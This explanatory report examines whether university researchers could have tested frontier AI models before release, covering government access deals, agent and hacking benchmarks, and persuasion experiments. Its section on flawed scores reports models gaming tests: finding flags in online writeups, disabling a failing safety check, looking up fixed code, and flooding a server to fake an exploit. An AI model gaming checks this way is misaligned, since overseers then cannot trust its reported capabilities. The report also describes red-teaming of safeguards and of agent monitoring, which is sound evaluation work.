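At the Downing Street meeting in May 2023, Sunak persuaded the three company heads to let his government test new models before release. The next month, he announced that they had promised "early or priority access." TIME reports that the companies and the government had negotiated this wording but not what it meant in practice.

British officials first asked for the models' weights. With the weights, testers could study a model's internal workings or retrain it as they liked. They could also run it on secure government computers and ask about nuclear secrets without the company seeing the questions. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from hostile states. If one government got the weights, others would ask for them too, including undemocratic ones.

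Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They still worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. Irving explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed help with experiments on one virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

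The agreement weakens the argument that universities lacked the equipment for pre-deployment testing, since testers could do it over an internet connection. In January 2025 UK AISI did not have the infrastructure or expertise to study a frontier model's weights, even if a company had provided them. Irving said that some experiments could be done only inside the companies, and that the institute would ask for weights again if it needed them. Neither UK AISI nor the universities could run tests that required this kind of access.

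Early access was also a smaller part of the institute's work than its reputation suggests. Of the 16 models UK AISI tested in its first year, TIME could identify only three frontier models that it had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The true number may be higher, but a university group with enough money could have tested many of the rest from its own campus.

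Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and The New York Times reported that no other government body outside the United States had the model for safety testing. Academics without access could not check the institute's results or run their own tests, however much computing power they had.

### Why companies admit so few testers

Security is the most obvious reason for companies to limit access to unreleased models, since every extra account is another way for a model or its secrets to leak. Promising to keep no logs is especially risky, because the company then can't see whether a tester is misusing the model. Companies can make that promise to one government body that vets its staff, but probably not to 50 university departments. Supporting each outside team also takes staff time just before a launch, when companies have little to spare.

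AI companies probably also have political reasons to give model access to governments rather than universities. Governments can pass laws that affect the companies, so helping them earns goodwill. A university group can offer useful findings, but it has no power to regulate, and its members will want to publish what they find.

OpenAI and Anthropic let ARC Evals, a group from the safety community, test unreleased models even though it was not a government body. A university group that accepted strict secrecy rules could presumably have done the same if the companies had trusted it. The safety community's personal links with company staff probably helped ARC Evals gain that trust.

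In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their organisations with privileges like those of employees. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the consulting company Accenture to set up an evaluation business. Critics question whether the evaluators will get enough time and information, and disputes over publishing the findings have already arisen. These conditions suit a consulting firm better than a university, because consultants don't need to publish.

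The paper also warns that evaluation on the companies' terms could serve the companies rather than the public, and could let companies or people with one outlook dominate the field. More access for academics would reduce that danger, since many of them study harms that neither the companies nor the safety community prioritizes. But the companies would have to let testers choose their own questions.

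### Legal protection for outside testers

UK AISI's red team can attack a chatbot's safeguards because its agreements with companies allow such work. A university group that does the same through an ordinary account may break the company's terms of use. The company could then close the account in the middle of a study or, in principle, sue.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor," under which companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. They would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts without a fair process. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly.

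The main objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A company that sees someone repeatedly asking for nerve agent recipes can't easily tell whether that person is a researcher or a criminal, and leaving the account open may do harm. Having researchers register in advance through a university would help companies tell the difference, though it would exclude independent researchers. Companies could also require testers to report dangerous answers privately before publishing.

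A safe harbor would mainly help academics who test safeguards, since ordinary question sets and uplift studies rarely look like attacks. It would not give anyone early access to a model or pay for the tokens. Some academics run safeguard tests without one, as the Italian group did with its poems.

### What an academic gains by joining

Joining UK AISI would solve most of these problems for an academic. The institute would pay for her tokens and arrange her access to models, and its agreements would cover her attacks on them. Someone who left OpenAI or Google DeepMind for the institute would usually lose computing power and access. If only resources had mattered, the institute should have found academics easier to attract than people from those companies.

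The institute's research on token limits suggests that people with university ties can do expensive testing once someone else pays. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* has five authors, all of whom worked at the institute and two of whom also gave university affiliations, one at Oxford and one at Harvard. The team tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of at least 5 million tokens per attempt. The paper does not mention how much experience the two with university affiliations had with such work before they joined, so it doesn't show how quickly an academic can learn it.

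Some of that experience is hard to get on a small budget. In long runs, the institute's staff used a second model to stop attempts in which the first kept giving the same answer, and reran any attempt in which a single call took more than 90 minutes. Someone who has only run short tests may never have faced these problems. They could learn the methods from the institute's free software and published papers, but a manager with a model to test next week might still prefer a candidate who had already used them.

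This disadvantage has probably grown since 2023. When HELM came out, a student could learn to test language models on question sets that cost as little as $85 to run. Now a single run of GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for agents, can cost more than $2,800, and few supervisors will pay that much for a student to practice.

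## Did academics know how to test agents and dangerous capabilities?

In mid-2023 very few people, in universities or elsewhere, had tested whether an AI agent could do something dangerous over many steps. The best-known independent team was about a year old and had publicly reported on two models. University groups began publishing agent benchmarks within months, and by late 2024 the American institute was using some of them in pre-deployment tests. Lack of experience is a reasonable explanation for whom the British Taskforce hired in its first few months, but a poor one for later hiring.

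### Agent testing when hiring began

ARC Evals, now called METR, grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's head, Beth Barnes, said in a podcast interview, Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), that she left OpenAI for the centre in summer 2022 and worked on evaluation there. OpenAI and Anthropic then let her team try early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. A list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the work on both models to March 2023, and the next entry is GPT-4o in August 2024. The list may be incomplete, because Barnes said there was other work for companies that she couldn't discuss.

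*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined "autonomous replication and adaptation," a model's ability to acquire money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and cope with obstacles on the way. The researchers built four agents, each a language model with software that let it issue commands, and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from searching a computer's files for a password to running a phishing attack on a chosen target. People watched over the agents, which completed only the easiest tasks.

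OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that the team found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. But the experiments were preliminary, and nobody had retrained the model for the tasks. The team also tested earlier versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI acknowledged that the final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Barnes later said her team had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and had done research collaborations rather than audits.

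ARC Evals, the leading team in the field, called its first public report on these tests a "pilot study." LessWrong's *METR (org)* page dates the announcement to 1 August 2023, so the Taskforce had started hiring before ARC Evals published a full account of its methods.

By contrast, the largest academic evaluation of the time, Stanford's HELM, consisted mostly of ordinary language tasks, such as answering questions or summarising news articles, even though the researchers had access to a closed model from Anthropic (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*). A few scenarios dealt with disinformation and toxic language. The researchers measured accuracy and up to six other qualities, such as whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. Models had previously been tested on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, which made them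 hard to compare, and HELM raised that to 96%.

Liang and colleagues gave every model in HELM the same short, simple prompts so that the comparison would be fair. They wrote that more sophisticated prompts would certainly have produced stronger results, and they found that changing the details of a prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. They clearly understood elicitation but had a good reason not to practise it. A government tester, by contrast, needs the best prompt for each model.

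There seems to be no published count of the people who had run agent evaluations by mid-2023. Kinniment and colleagues' report has 13 authors, and the AI companies had some staff doing similar work. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, an October 2023 survey of the field, described agent evaluation as "in its infancy." Even if the number was several times 13, two governments could not have staffed their testing teams with people who had done this work before. Most recruits, whether from companies or universities, would have had to learn it after they were hired.

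### How quickly universities caught up

University language researchers had helped invent the agents. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google introduced ReAct, the simple loop of reasoning and acting that many agents run on. Both government institutes later used a version of it.

In the second half of 2023, university groups led the work on three well-known agent benchmarks: WebArena from Carnegie Mellon, AgentBench from Tsinghua, and SWE-bench from Princeton and Chicago. WebArena tests agents on working websites of four common kinds, and the best agent built on GPT-4 initially succeeded 10.59% of the time. None of the three benchmarks was designed to test dangerous capabilities, but building WebArena's imitation websites gave researchers experience with much of the engineering that government agent evaluations require.

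SWE-bench consists of about 2,300 real faults in open-source software. An agent receives a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and has to fix it. The agent scores only if the changed code passes a set of automated tests. The best model in the original paper solved about 2% of the problems. By August 2024 GPT-4o solved 19%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

Academic work on dangerous agents took longer. The first university benchmarks of hacking challenges used problems from competitions for high school and university students. UK AISI and OpenAI had sets with harder challenges, but outsiders could not run them. In August 2024, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) provided 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions, with all the code. All 27 authors were at Stanford.

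A Cybench agent gets a description of its goal, some files and usually the address of a server with a security flaw. It runs commands on a separate machine that has standard hacking tools, and tries to find the flag, a secret string of text. In one challenge, the server asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The agent can find the username and password in one of the files. Another file shows that the server's check on the code is loose enough to accept the value "true", so the agent can send that instead and get in. The agent scores 1 if it submits the flag and 0 otherwise.

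All-or-nothing scoring hides partial progress, so the researchers also divided each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password. In an example run on the challenge above, GPT-4o answered four out of five questions correctly. To make sure every challenge was solvable, they wrote a program to solve each one and reran these programs automatically whenever the benchmark changed.

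The researchers estimated each challenge's difficulty from how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without the smaller questions to guide them, the best of the eight models tested could solve only challenges that had taken humans 11 minutes or less. The researchers also compared four agent designs for the two strongest models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with web search or a fuller command line, while GPT-4o did worse. This comparison was elicitation research, so at least one university was doing such research by 2024.

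Models have improved greatly since then. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that their average success rate on the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. The institute also reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Cybench's first results are now out of date, although the American centre was still running the benchmark in 2025.

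### University benchmarks in official tests

In October 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it (joint report, US AISI and UK AISI 2024). The American testers used a public benchmark in each of the four areas they covered.

| Area | Benchmark | What the model does | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench | Answers multiple-choice questions about practical research | FutureHouse, a non-profit |
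| Hacking | Cybench | Breaks into systems to find a flag | Stanford |
| AI development | MLAgentBench | Carries out machine learning experiments | Stanford |
| Safeguards | HarmBench | Receives harmful requests while testers try to get past its refusals | University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety and others |

The American institute was using Cybench about two months after it was published. The British testers used both public and private tasks in their hacking tests, and did not publish their biology findings. Companies used academic work too. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's ability to act on its own using SWE-bench, alongside machine learning tasks from METR. The model failed all ten trials on the METR tasks.

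A tester needs more than a benchmark. In the joint test, staff first ran a practice set of tasks and read the results for anything that might be holding the model back. They then changed the prompts and the software, ran the full set, reviewed the results again and found a few more bugs. Barnes had described much the same procedure when Filan asked her how an evaluation differs from a benchmark. Christiano, who had started ARC Evals, was the American institute's head of testing, so he may have brought the method with him.

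The biology results show how much this work matters. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts on LAB-Bench's questions about DNA and protein sequences, but it did better than the experts when the testers gave it software tools.

The joint test is evidence that academics had something to offer on dangerous capabilities, but it may also help explain why the institutes did not hire more of them. Universities publish their benchmarks for free, so an institute can use Cybench without employing anyone from Stanford, though it still needs people who can tell when a benchmark's results are wrong.

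### When the score is wrong

Barnes thought academics were often careless with data sets. She said making a good one is tedious, because someone has to organise people and check for silly mistakes, while a researcher can get a reasonable share of the academic credit just by publishing something. She described people making strong claims from data sets in which a fifth of the answers looked wrong. This was her impression rather than a count, and METR's reputation depends on doing better. But later audits have found real problems in benchmarks from universities.

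In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search its old test records for cases where a model had succeeded by cheating, and people checked the cases it reported. GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges three times by finding the answer in explanations that competitors had posted online of how they won. In another case, someone had accidentally left a flag in a settings file that agents could open.

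SWE-bench Verified, a smaller and more carefully checked version of SWE-bench, had a different weakness. On 5 of 498 problems, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the fault. In one of these, a bug made a safety check in the program fail, and the model switched the check off.

The most damaging cases were on CVE-Bench, in which an agent has to exploit a known security flaw. The agent proves success by causing an effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially written request to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an unlimited stream of random data. The scoring software checked only whether the server was still responding, so it recorded a success.

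Suppose two models attempt CAISI's 15 CVE-Bench tasks. Model A exploits the intended flaw in seven and scores 47%. Model B exploits it in only five, but gets credit for three more by overwhelming the server, and scores 53%. A minister would conclude that B was the more dangerous model, although its true score was 33%. On the much larger SWE-bench Verified, three false successes would have raised B's score by less than one percentage point. A loophole therefore distorts scores most on a small benchmark, and the most realistic agent tests tend to be small because they are expensive.

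Statistics can help account for chance but not for loopholes in the tasks. The institutes estimate how much a score might vary with a different choice of tasks by calculating the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For a model that solves about half of 15 tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a careful reader would not make much of a 6-point gap between A and B. But if many tasks had the same loophole, adding more such tasks would shrink the standard error and make the wrong answer look more certain.

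Even a correct score can mislead if the reader doesn't know how many attempts the model got. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 95% of its coding interview questions in at least one of 100 tries. A model with a 3% chance of success on each try would get the same score (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This way of scoring makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, but it would greatly overstate the usefulness of a model whose users have to trust its first answer.

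Bad scoring can also make models look worse than they are. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

CAISI found successful cheating relatively rare on most of the benchmarks it used, though its search may have missed some cases. Some of the cheating resulted from CAISI's own choices rather than flaws in the benchmarks. CAISI had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software, and OpenAI's o3 used it to look up the corrected code. Other testers make such mistakes too. Barnes described METR tasks that worked on a researcher's laptop but became impossible in a data centre, because a website classified the agent as a bot.

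Some of the best work on these problems has come from universities. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard used a language model to read agents' logs and found agents looking up a benchmark online instead of solving the task. UK AISI worked with outside researchers on its checklist for agent benchmarks and on the Oxford-led review of language model benchmarks. The institute evidently valued this expertise, but it got at least some of it by collaborating rather than by hiring specialists to run its tests.

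People in the safety community were encountering problems that social scientists have studied for decades. An Anthropic engineer who tried one of METR's tasks scored zero because they spent all their time on an ambitious idea that didn't work. Barnes compared the difficulty to that of designing a job interview, where a good candidate may misunderstand the question or a weak one may have seen it before. Filan suggested that the problem resembled construct validity in surveys, a concept already familiar to psychologists who design tests.

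### Experiments on people

University methods have been most useful in UK AISI's research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds better than skilled humans. The paper, first released in June and later revised, has eight authors. Three work at both Oxford and UK AISI, three only at universities and two only at UK AISI.

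In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the participant to a text conversation with a human or an AI, typically lasting 14 minutes, and asked for a second rating. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders moved opinion than the control conversation did, and how much further the AI moved it than each human group did.

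| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
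| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to help the humans do well. The debaters chose the topics, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to be statistically significant.

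To find out why the AI won, the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

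Another experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects had almost disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to charity. A government that saw only the first results might have greatly overestimated how much one conversation with a chatbot could sway an election.

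These results are believable almost entirely because the study used standard social science methods: random assignment, a control group, published plans, and a check on whether the people who came back differed from those who did not. The main AI skills it required were prompting and building the software for the conversations. The study has limits, since the participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, but an engineer from an AI company would not have designed it better. This is also the kind of testing for which the institute most clearly hired academics, beginning with Summerfield, who co-wrote the study.

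### How long would the rest have taken to learn?

In 2023, university researchers knew how to measure things and design experiments, but few had experience with elicitation, specific threats, or building agent tests quickly. UK AISI's progress gives some idea of how long these skills take to acquire. In June 2023, its parent department had one AI researcher. In May 2024, the institute claimed that its agents had put it "firmly in the top 3 teams" on the GAIA benchmark, which had come out six months earlier.

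The claim is the institute's own, and a place on such a ranking depends partly on who else enters. The team also had more than 30 technical researchers by then, some with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft. GAIA therefore shows what a well-funded group with good engineers could learn in 11 months, not what a lecturer could learn alone. But few of those researchers can have had much practice with agents when they joined, because so little agent testing had been done.

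ARC Evals learned at least as fast. Barnes began in summer 2022, and her team was testing GPT-4 by March 2023, with hardly any earlier work to copy. Stanford is the best example of academics moving into agent testing. Percy Liang led HELM, which came out in November 2022, and was a senior author on Cybench 21 months later. Learning to test agents probably took his group much less time than that, since they were also doing other research and had to build 40 challenges.

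By mid-2024, newcomers had much less to work out themselves because they could download UK AISI's testing software and several agent benchmarks for free. A language researcher who programmed every day could probably have run an existing agent test within a few weeks and designed a reasonable new one within three to six months. A professor who had not written code for years, or a psychologist with no programming experience, would have taken longer.

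Elicitation is harder to learn from a manual. Barnes said in 2024 that nobody had a systematic way to be sure a tester had not missed some trick. Before GPT-4's release, her team forecast how soon the public would get more out of the model than they had, and there were fewer surprises than they expected. A small team with a few months' practice had apparently not missed very much, so a capable academic might have reached a similar standard in about the same time.

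Knowledge of threats takes years to acquire, but the safety community lacked some of it too. Barnes said it was hard to work on a hacking task that nobody on her team understood. The British institute pairs AI researchers with security specialists or biologists for this reason, and an academic could have joined such a pair as easily as someone from a company.

METR did not seem to consider experience with agents essential. In July 2024 Barnes said the organization badly needed machine learning researchers and research engineers, because only they could devise and check tasks about AI research, but she did not ask for people who had already run agent evaluations. If the leading specialists were willing to train people without that experience, the institutes could have been too.

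In the summer of 2023, however, the Taskforce had little time to train people. It began hiring four months before the summit, so someone who needed three to six months to learn would have become useful just before the summit or after it. The department also had almost nobody who could teach them. For the first few jobs, it was sensible to prefer people who had already worked on dangerous capabilities, most of whom were in companies or the safety community. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers who could help a new colleague, so it no longer had to build a team from nothing before the next summit, which was due in Seoul that May.

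Inexperience may be a better reason for passing over academics now than it was in 2024. Agent tests have become too expensive for most university groups to practise on, and some of the most useful experience comes only from working inside AI companies. In 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and agent monitoring, and found several new weaknesses. A university researcher could learn to do this work, but she would first need a company to give her access.

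## Could a university consortium or a university-hosted institute have done the testing?

The American consortium was a poor place to test unreleased models, because its members included the companies that made the models and many of their competitors. A single university-run centre could probably have done the work if it had permanent staff and strict secrecy rules. American universities already run laboratories like that for the military. But most testers at such a centre would be full-time researchers and engineers, and few would be professors or students from a language research group.

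### Who joined the American consortium

NIST invited organisations to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, a day after the government announced the institute. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST sought expertise in many subjects, including red-teaming, testing methods, fairness and psychometrics, the science of designing psychological tests. The idea of construct validity comes from psychometrics, so NIST was looking for people who could judge whether a test measured the right thing.

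NIST first gave organisations a month to apply (NIST, 2023), but accepted letters until 15 January 2024. It received more than 600, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, reported that NIST chose 200 of them, but NIST took complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, and CAISI said it would continue admitting organisations that had applied before the deadline. Membership therefore didn't show that NIST thought a group especially good at testing.

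When the consortium started in February 2024, NIST called it "the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date." The first membership list (NIST, 2024) has about 225 entries, of which 38 are universities or parts of universities. These include the Stanford centre behind HELM, as well as Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, whose researchers had just built well-known agent benchmarks. The safety organisations METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety also joined, as did the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

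Many other members, such as the New York Public Library, the National Retail Federation and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids, had no obvious team for testing AI models. NIST's description was generous, but the consortium gave the government a formal link to several of the best academic evaluation groups in the country.

A link with a university does not guarantee a link with its evaluation researchers, however. NIST published members' statements about the launch. Carnegie Mellon's came from the dean of its college of information systems and public policy, who welcomed "the platform for these conversations," and Cornell's came from its vice president for research. METR's, by contrast, came from Elizabeth Barnes, whose job was running tests.

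### What membership involves

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, the standard American contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. The laboratory can share its staff, equipment and buildings but cannot pay its partner. Members contribute experts, data, models, software, computing infrastructure, or space for researchers and workshops.

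Joining is free, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), but a university still has to pay anyone it assigns to the work. Half of one postdoc's time would cost about $33,000 a year before benefits and overheads, based on the median salary for an American postdoc in computing. Microsoft could easily afford that, but most university groups would need a grant.

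Membership in the consortium does not entitle anyone to see a company's unreleased model. A company can offer models to the consortium, but NIST does not promise to use them. In the founding notice, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent." A company with an unreleased model would not welcome that, though academics would.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, individuals can't join on their own, and each organisation must name everyone who contributes, including temporary and informal helpers. New people can't start until NIST returns a signed amendment to the agreement. If a professor needed a student's help with software, that wait might be longer than a developer's whole testing window.

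### What the members produced

NIST asked the consortium mainly for things that testers need, such as benchmarks for harmful capabilities, guidance on red-teaming and test environments. The founding notice also mentions evaluating "test systems and prototypes," but the purpose was to improve future measurement.

Consortium members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists five subjects they had worked on: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. They presented a template for organisations to report how they manage those risks. They also discussed how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and how well safeguards prevent misuse. This work could help a tester, but NIST's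 summary contains no test results for any model.

One member who attended the event, Borhane Blili-Hamelin of BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, said he was "in awe" of the work of NIST and institute staff (Werner 2024, *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). He valued having a lasting place for outsiders to work together on evaluation. The report appeared on his employer's website and advertised the company's part in the event, so it is weak evidence of what the consortium achieved, but it does suggest that members gained more than publicity.

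FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly unfair, because NIST did publish its summary of the December meeting. But the summary mostly lists subjects and does not show what any university contributed.

The consortium's members do not appear to have tested an unreleased model as a group. Edwards (2024) reported in *US AI Safety Institute Inks Research & Testing Agreements With OpenAI, Anthropic* that the two companies signed testing agreements directly with the American institute in August 2024. Both had belonged to the consortium for six months by then, so membership evidently did not give the government the access it wanted.

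In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with CAISI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. A leak of such a version would be worse than a leak of the ordinary model. The agreements let evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. As far as public announcements show, these evaluators, not the consortium, were the centre's main source of outside help with the tests.

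The centre could have used more help. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said it had less staff and computing power than the big companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Her research centre was on the consortium's first membership list.

In October 2025, CAISI turned to a contractor for new benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Signature Science (2025) announced that it could receive up to $3 million in orders for them. The consortium already had a task group on the same risks, but NIST did not pay its members, whereas a contractor has to deliver what the customer orders.

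### The relaunch in 2026

In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited more organisations to join. The consortium had by then brought together more than 280 organisations, according to NIST (2026). Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment. NIST now wanted the consortium to promote innovation and the use of American AI as well as better measurement, and announced six task groups. The table roughly matches these groups with the academics who could contribute most.

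| Task group | Planned work | Closest academic specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards | Early drafts of standards for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements | Software engineering |
| Annotation for risks and validity | Tools for NIST's programme on the risks and effects of AI | Natural language processing, social science |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A list of gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Machine learning, natural language processing, psychometrics |
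| Bias and limitations of generative AI | Ways to reduce false information, leaks, bad reasoning and attacks, so that intelligence analysts can use language models | Natural language processing, computer security |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing data, models, systems and tests | Machine learning |
| Chemical and biological security | Sharing of methods for measuring AI's effect on these risks | Chemistry, biology |

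University language researchers would be useful in at least three of these groups, so the consortium suits them much better than the Taskforce's 2023 advertisements for software engineers did. But most of the planned work is about methods and standards. The fixed text that NIST gives members for public statements about the consortium includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium." This text dates from 2026, so it can't prove what happened in 2024, but it fits the earlier record. MeriTalk (2026) likewise named CAISI, not the consortium, as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models.

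The same text limits what academics can say about their part in the work. They may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send the agency a draft of any opinion article or similar piece for clearance. The rule covers statements about the consortium, so it may not affect research papers.

The long gap between activities is probably a bigger problem for academics. At the December 2024 meeting, NIST expected to accept new applications in 2025, but did not do so until May 2026. It then expected work to "resume in earnest" that August. A professor could not sensibly plan a student's thesis around a project that might stop for more than a year.

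According to PolicyRisk's summary of the official notice, NIST may form separate groups for national security research, choose their members itself and impose extra security rules. This change could bring the consortium closer to real testing. NIST planned to settle the requirements for secret work after the relaunch. A small group could include a few universities and leave out the companies.

### Why a large group is bad at secret tests

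The risk of a leak grows with the number of people involved. Suppose each of 280 members names two people, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a model's secrets in a given year. The chance that at least one of the 560 leaks something is about 43% (1 − 0.999⁵⁶⁰). For an institute with a dozen staff, the chance is about 1%. The true risk per person is unknown, but people in a large group would have to be far more careful than those in a small one for the two groups to be equally safe.

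Competition makes this worse, because if Anthropic shared an unreleased model with the whole consortium, OpenAI and Google would receive it too. They could learn what it was good at, and perhaps how to copy it, before its release. The companies also have a stake in the testing methods. A developer may sincerely prefer a benchmark on which its own model does well, and its staff usually have more time for committee work than professors do.

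Liability is harder to divide among many organisations. A developer would want to know in advance which organisation would be responsible if someone stole a test account for a model without safeguards and used it to plan an attack. One agency and one company can settle this in a single agreement, but dozens of universities would each have their own lawyers and insurers. State laws also often restrict public universities from promising to cover another party's losses.

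Some of the tests are legally risky. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study how AI could help with weapons may accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. This makes uplift studies with real tasks especially difficult, so researchers often use harmless tasks instead, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant data on threats is also classified. A university lawyer would be reluctant to approve more realistic tests without clear permission from the government.

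Large groups also decide slowly. A consortium would need to agree on the tasks, the scoring and the wording of the report, and any member might object to a conclusion that hurt its business. UK AISI, by contrast, published its results for Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Academics also could not design their tests to fit the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

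NIST could have avoided most of these problems by choosing three or four universities from the list and signing a separate agreement with them. There is a precedent in industry. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon arranged for the Gomes Group, a chemistry research group at Carnegie Mellon, to test what its Nova models could do with chemicals. One evaluation used 1,810 prompts about the "NFPA diamond," the coloured label that warns firefighters about a chemical's hazards. The researchers also examined scenarios in which someone buys chemicals or mixes them remotely.

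The example shows that a university group can do sensitive tests for a developer, although Amazon's account is brief and a company has reason to praise the testers it chose. Carnegie Mellon was in the consortium, but these tests came from an arrangement with one company. The work didn't require consortium membership and probably didn't result from it.

### Institutes built around research bodies

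Other governments gave universities and public research bodies a larger part from the start. The table shows five of these arrangements.

| Country | Where the institute is | What researchers outside government do |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Host the institute and do its research |
| Canada | The federal innovation department | Lead independent research through CIFAR |
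| South Korea | The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public body | Provide the host and much of the technical expertise |
| India | A hub with partner institutions | Work on projects at universities and other institutions |
| France | A network that the national security secretariat helps to steer | Contribute through Inria, the national computer science institute |

Singapore has the clearest case of a university-hosted institute. In May 2024, its government designated an existing university centre as the national AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues put the centre's original funding, in 2022, at $37 million. Writing in 2024, they did not yet have enough information to tell whether it had become similar to the British and American institutes or had mainly gained a new title.

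Canada separated research from government more clearly. It set aside C$50 million for its institute, which opened in November 2024. CIFAR runs a programme in which independent researchers choose their own problems, while the National Research Council, a government body, works on official priorities. Two professors direct the CIFAR programme, Catherine Régis of Montreal and Nicolas Papernot of Toronto, who specialises in the security and privacy of machine learning. Canadian academics therefore had a prominent role from the beginning, but they led research rather than testing models in the week before release.

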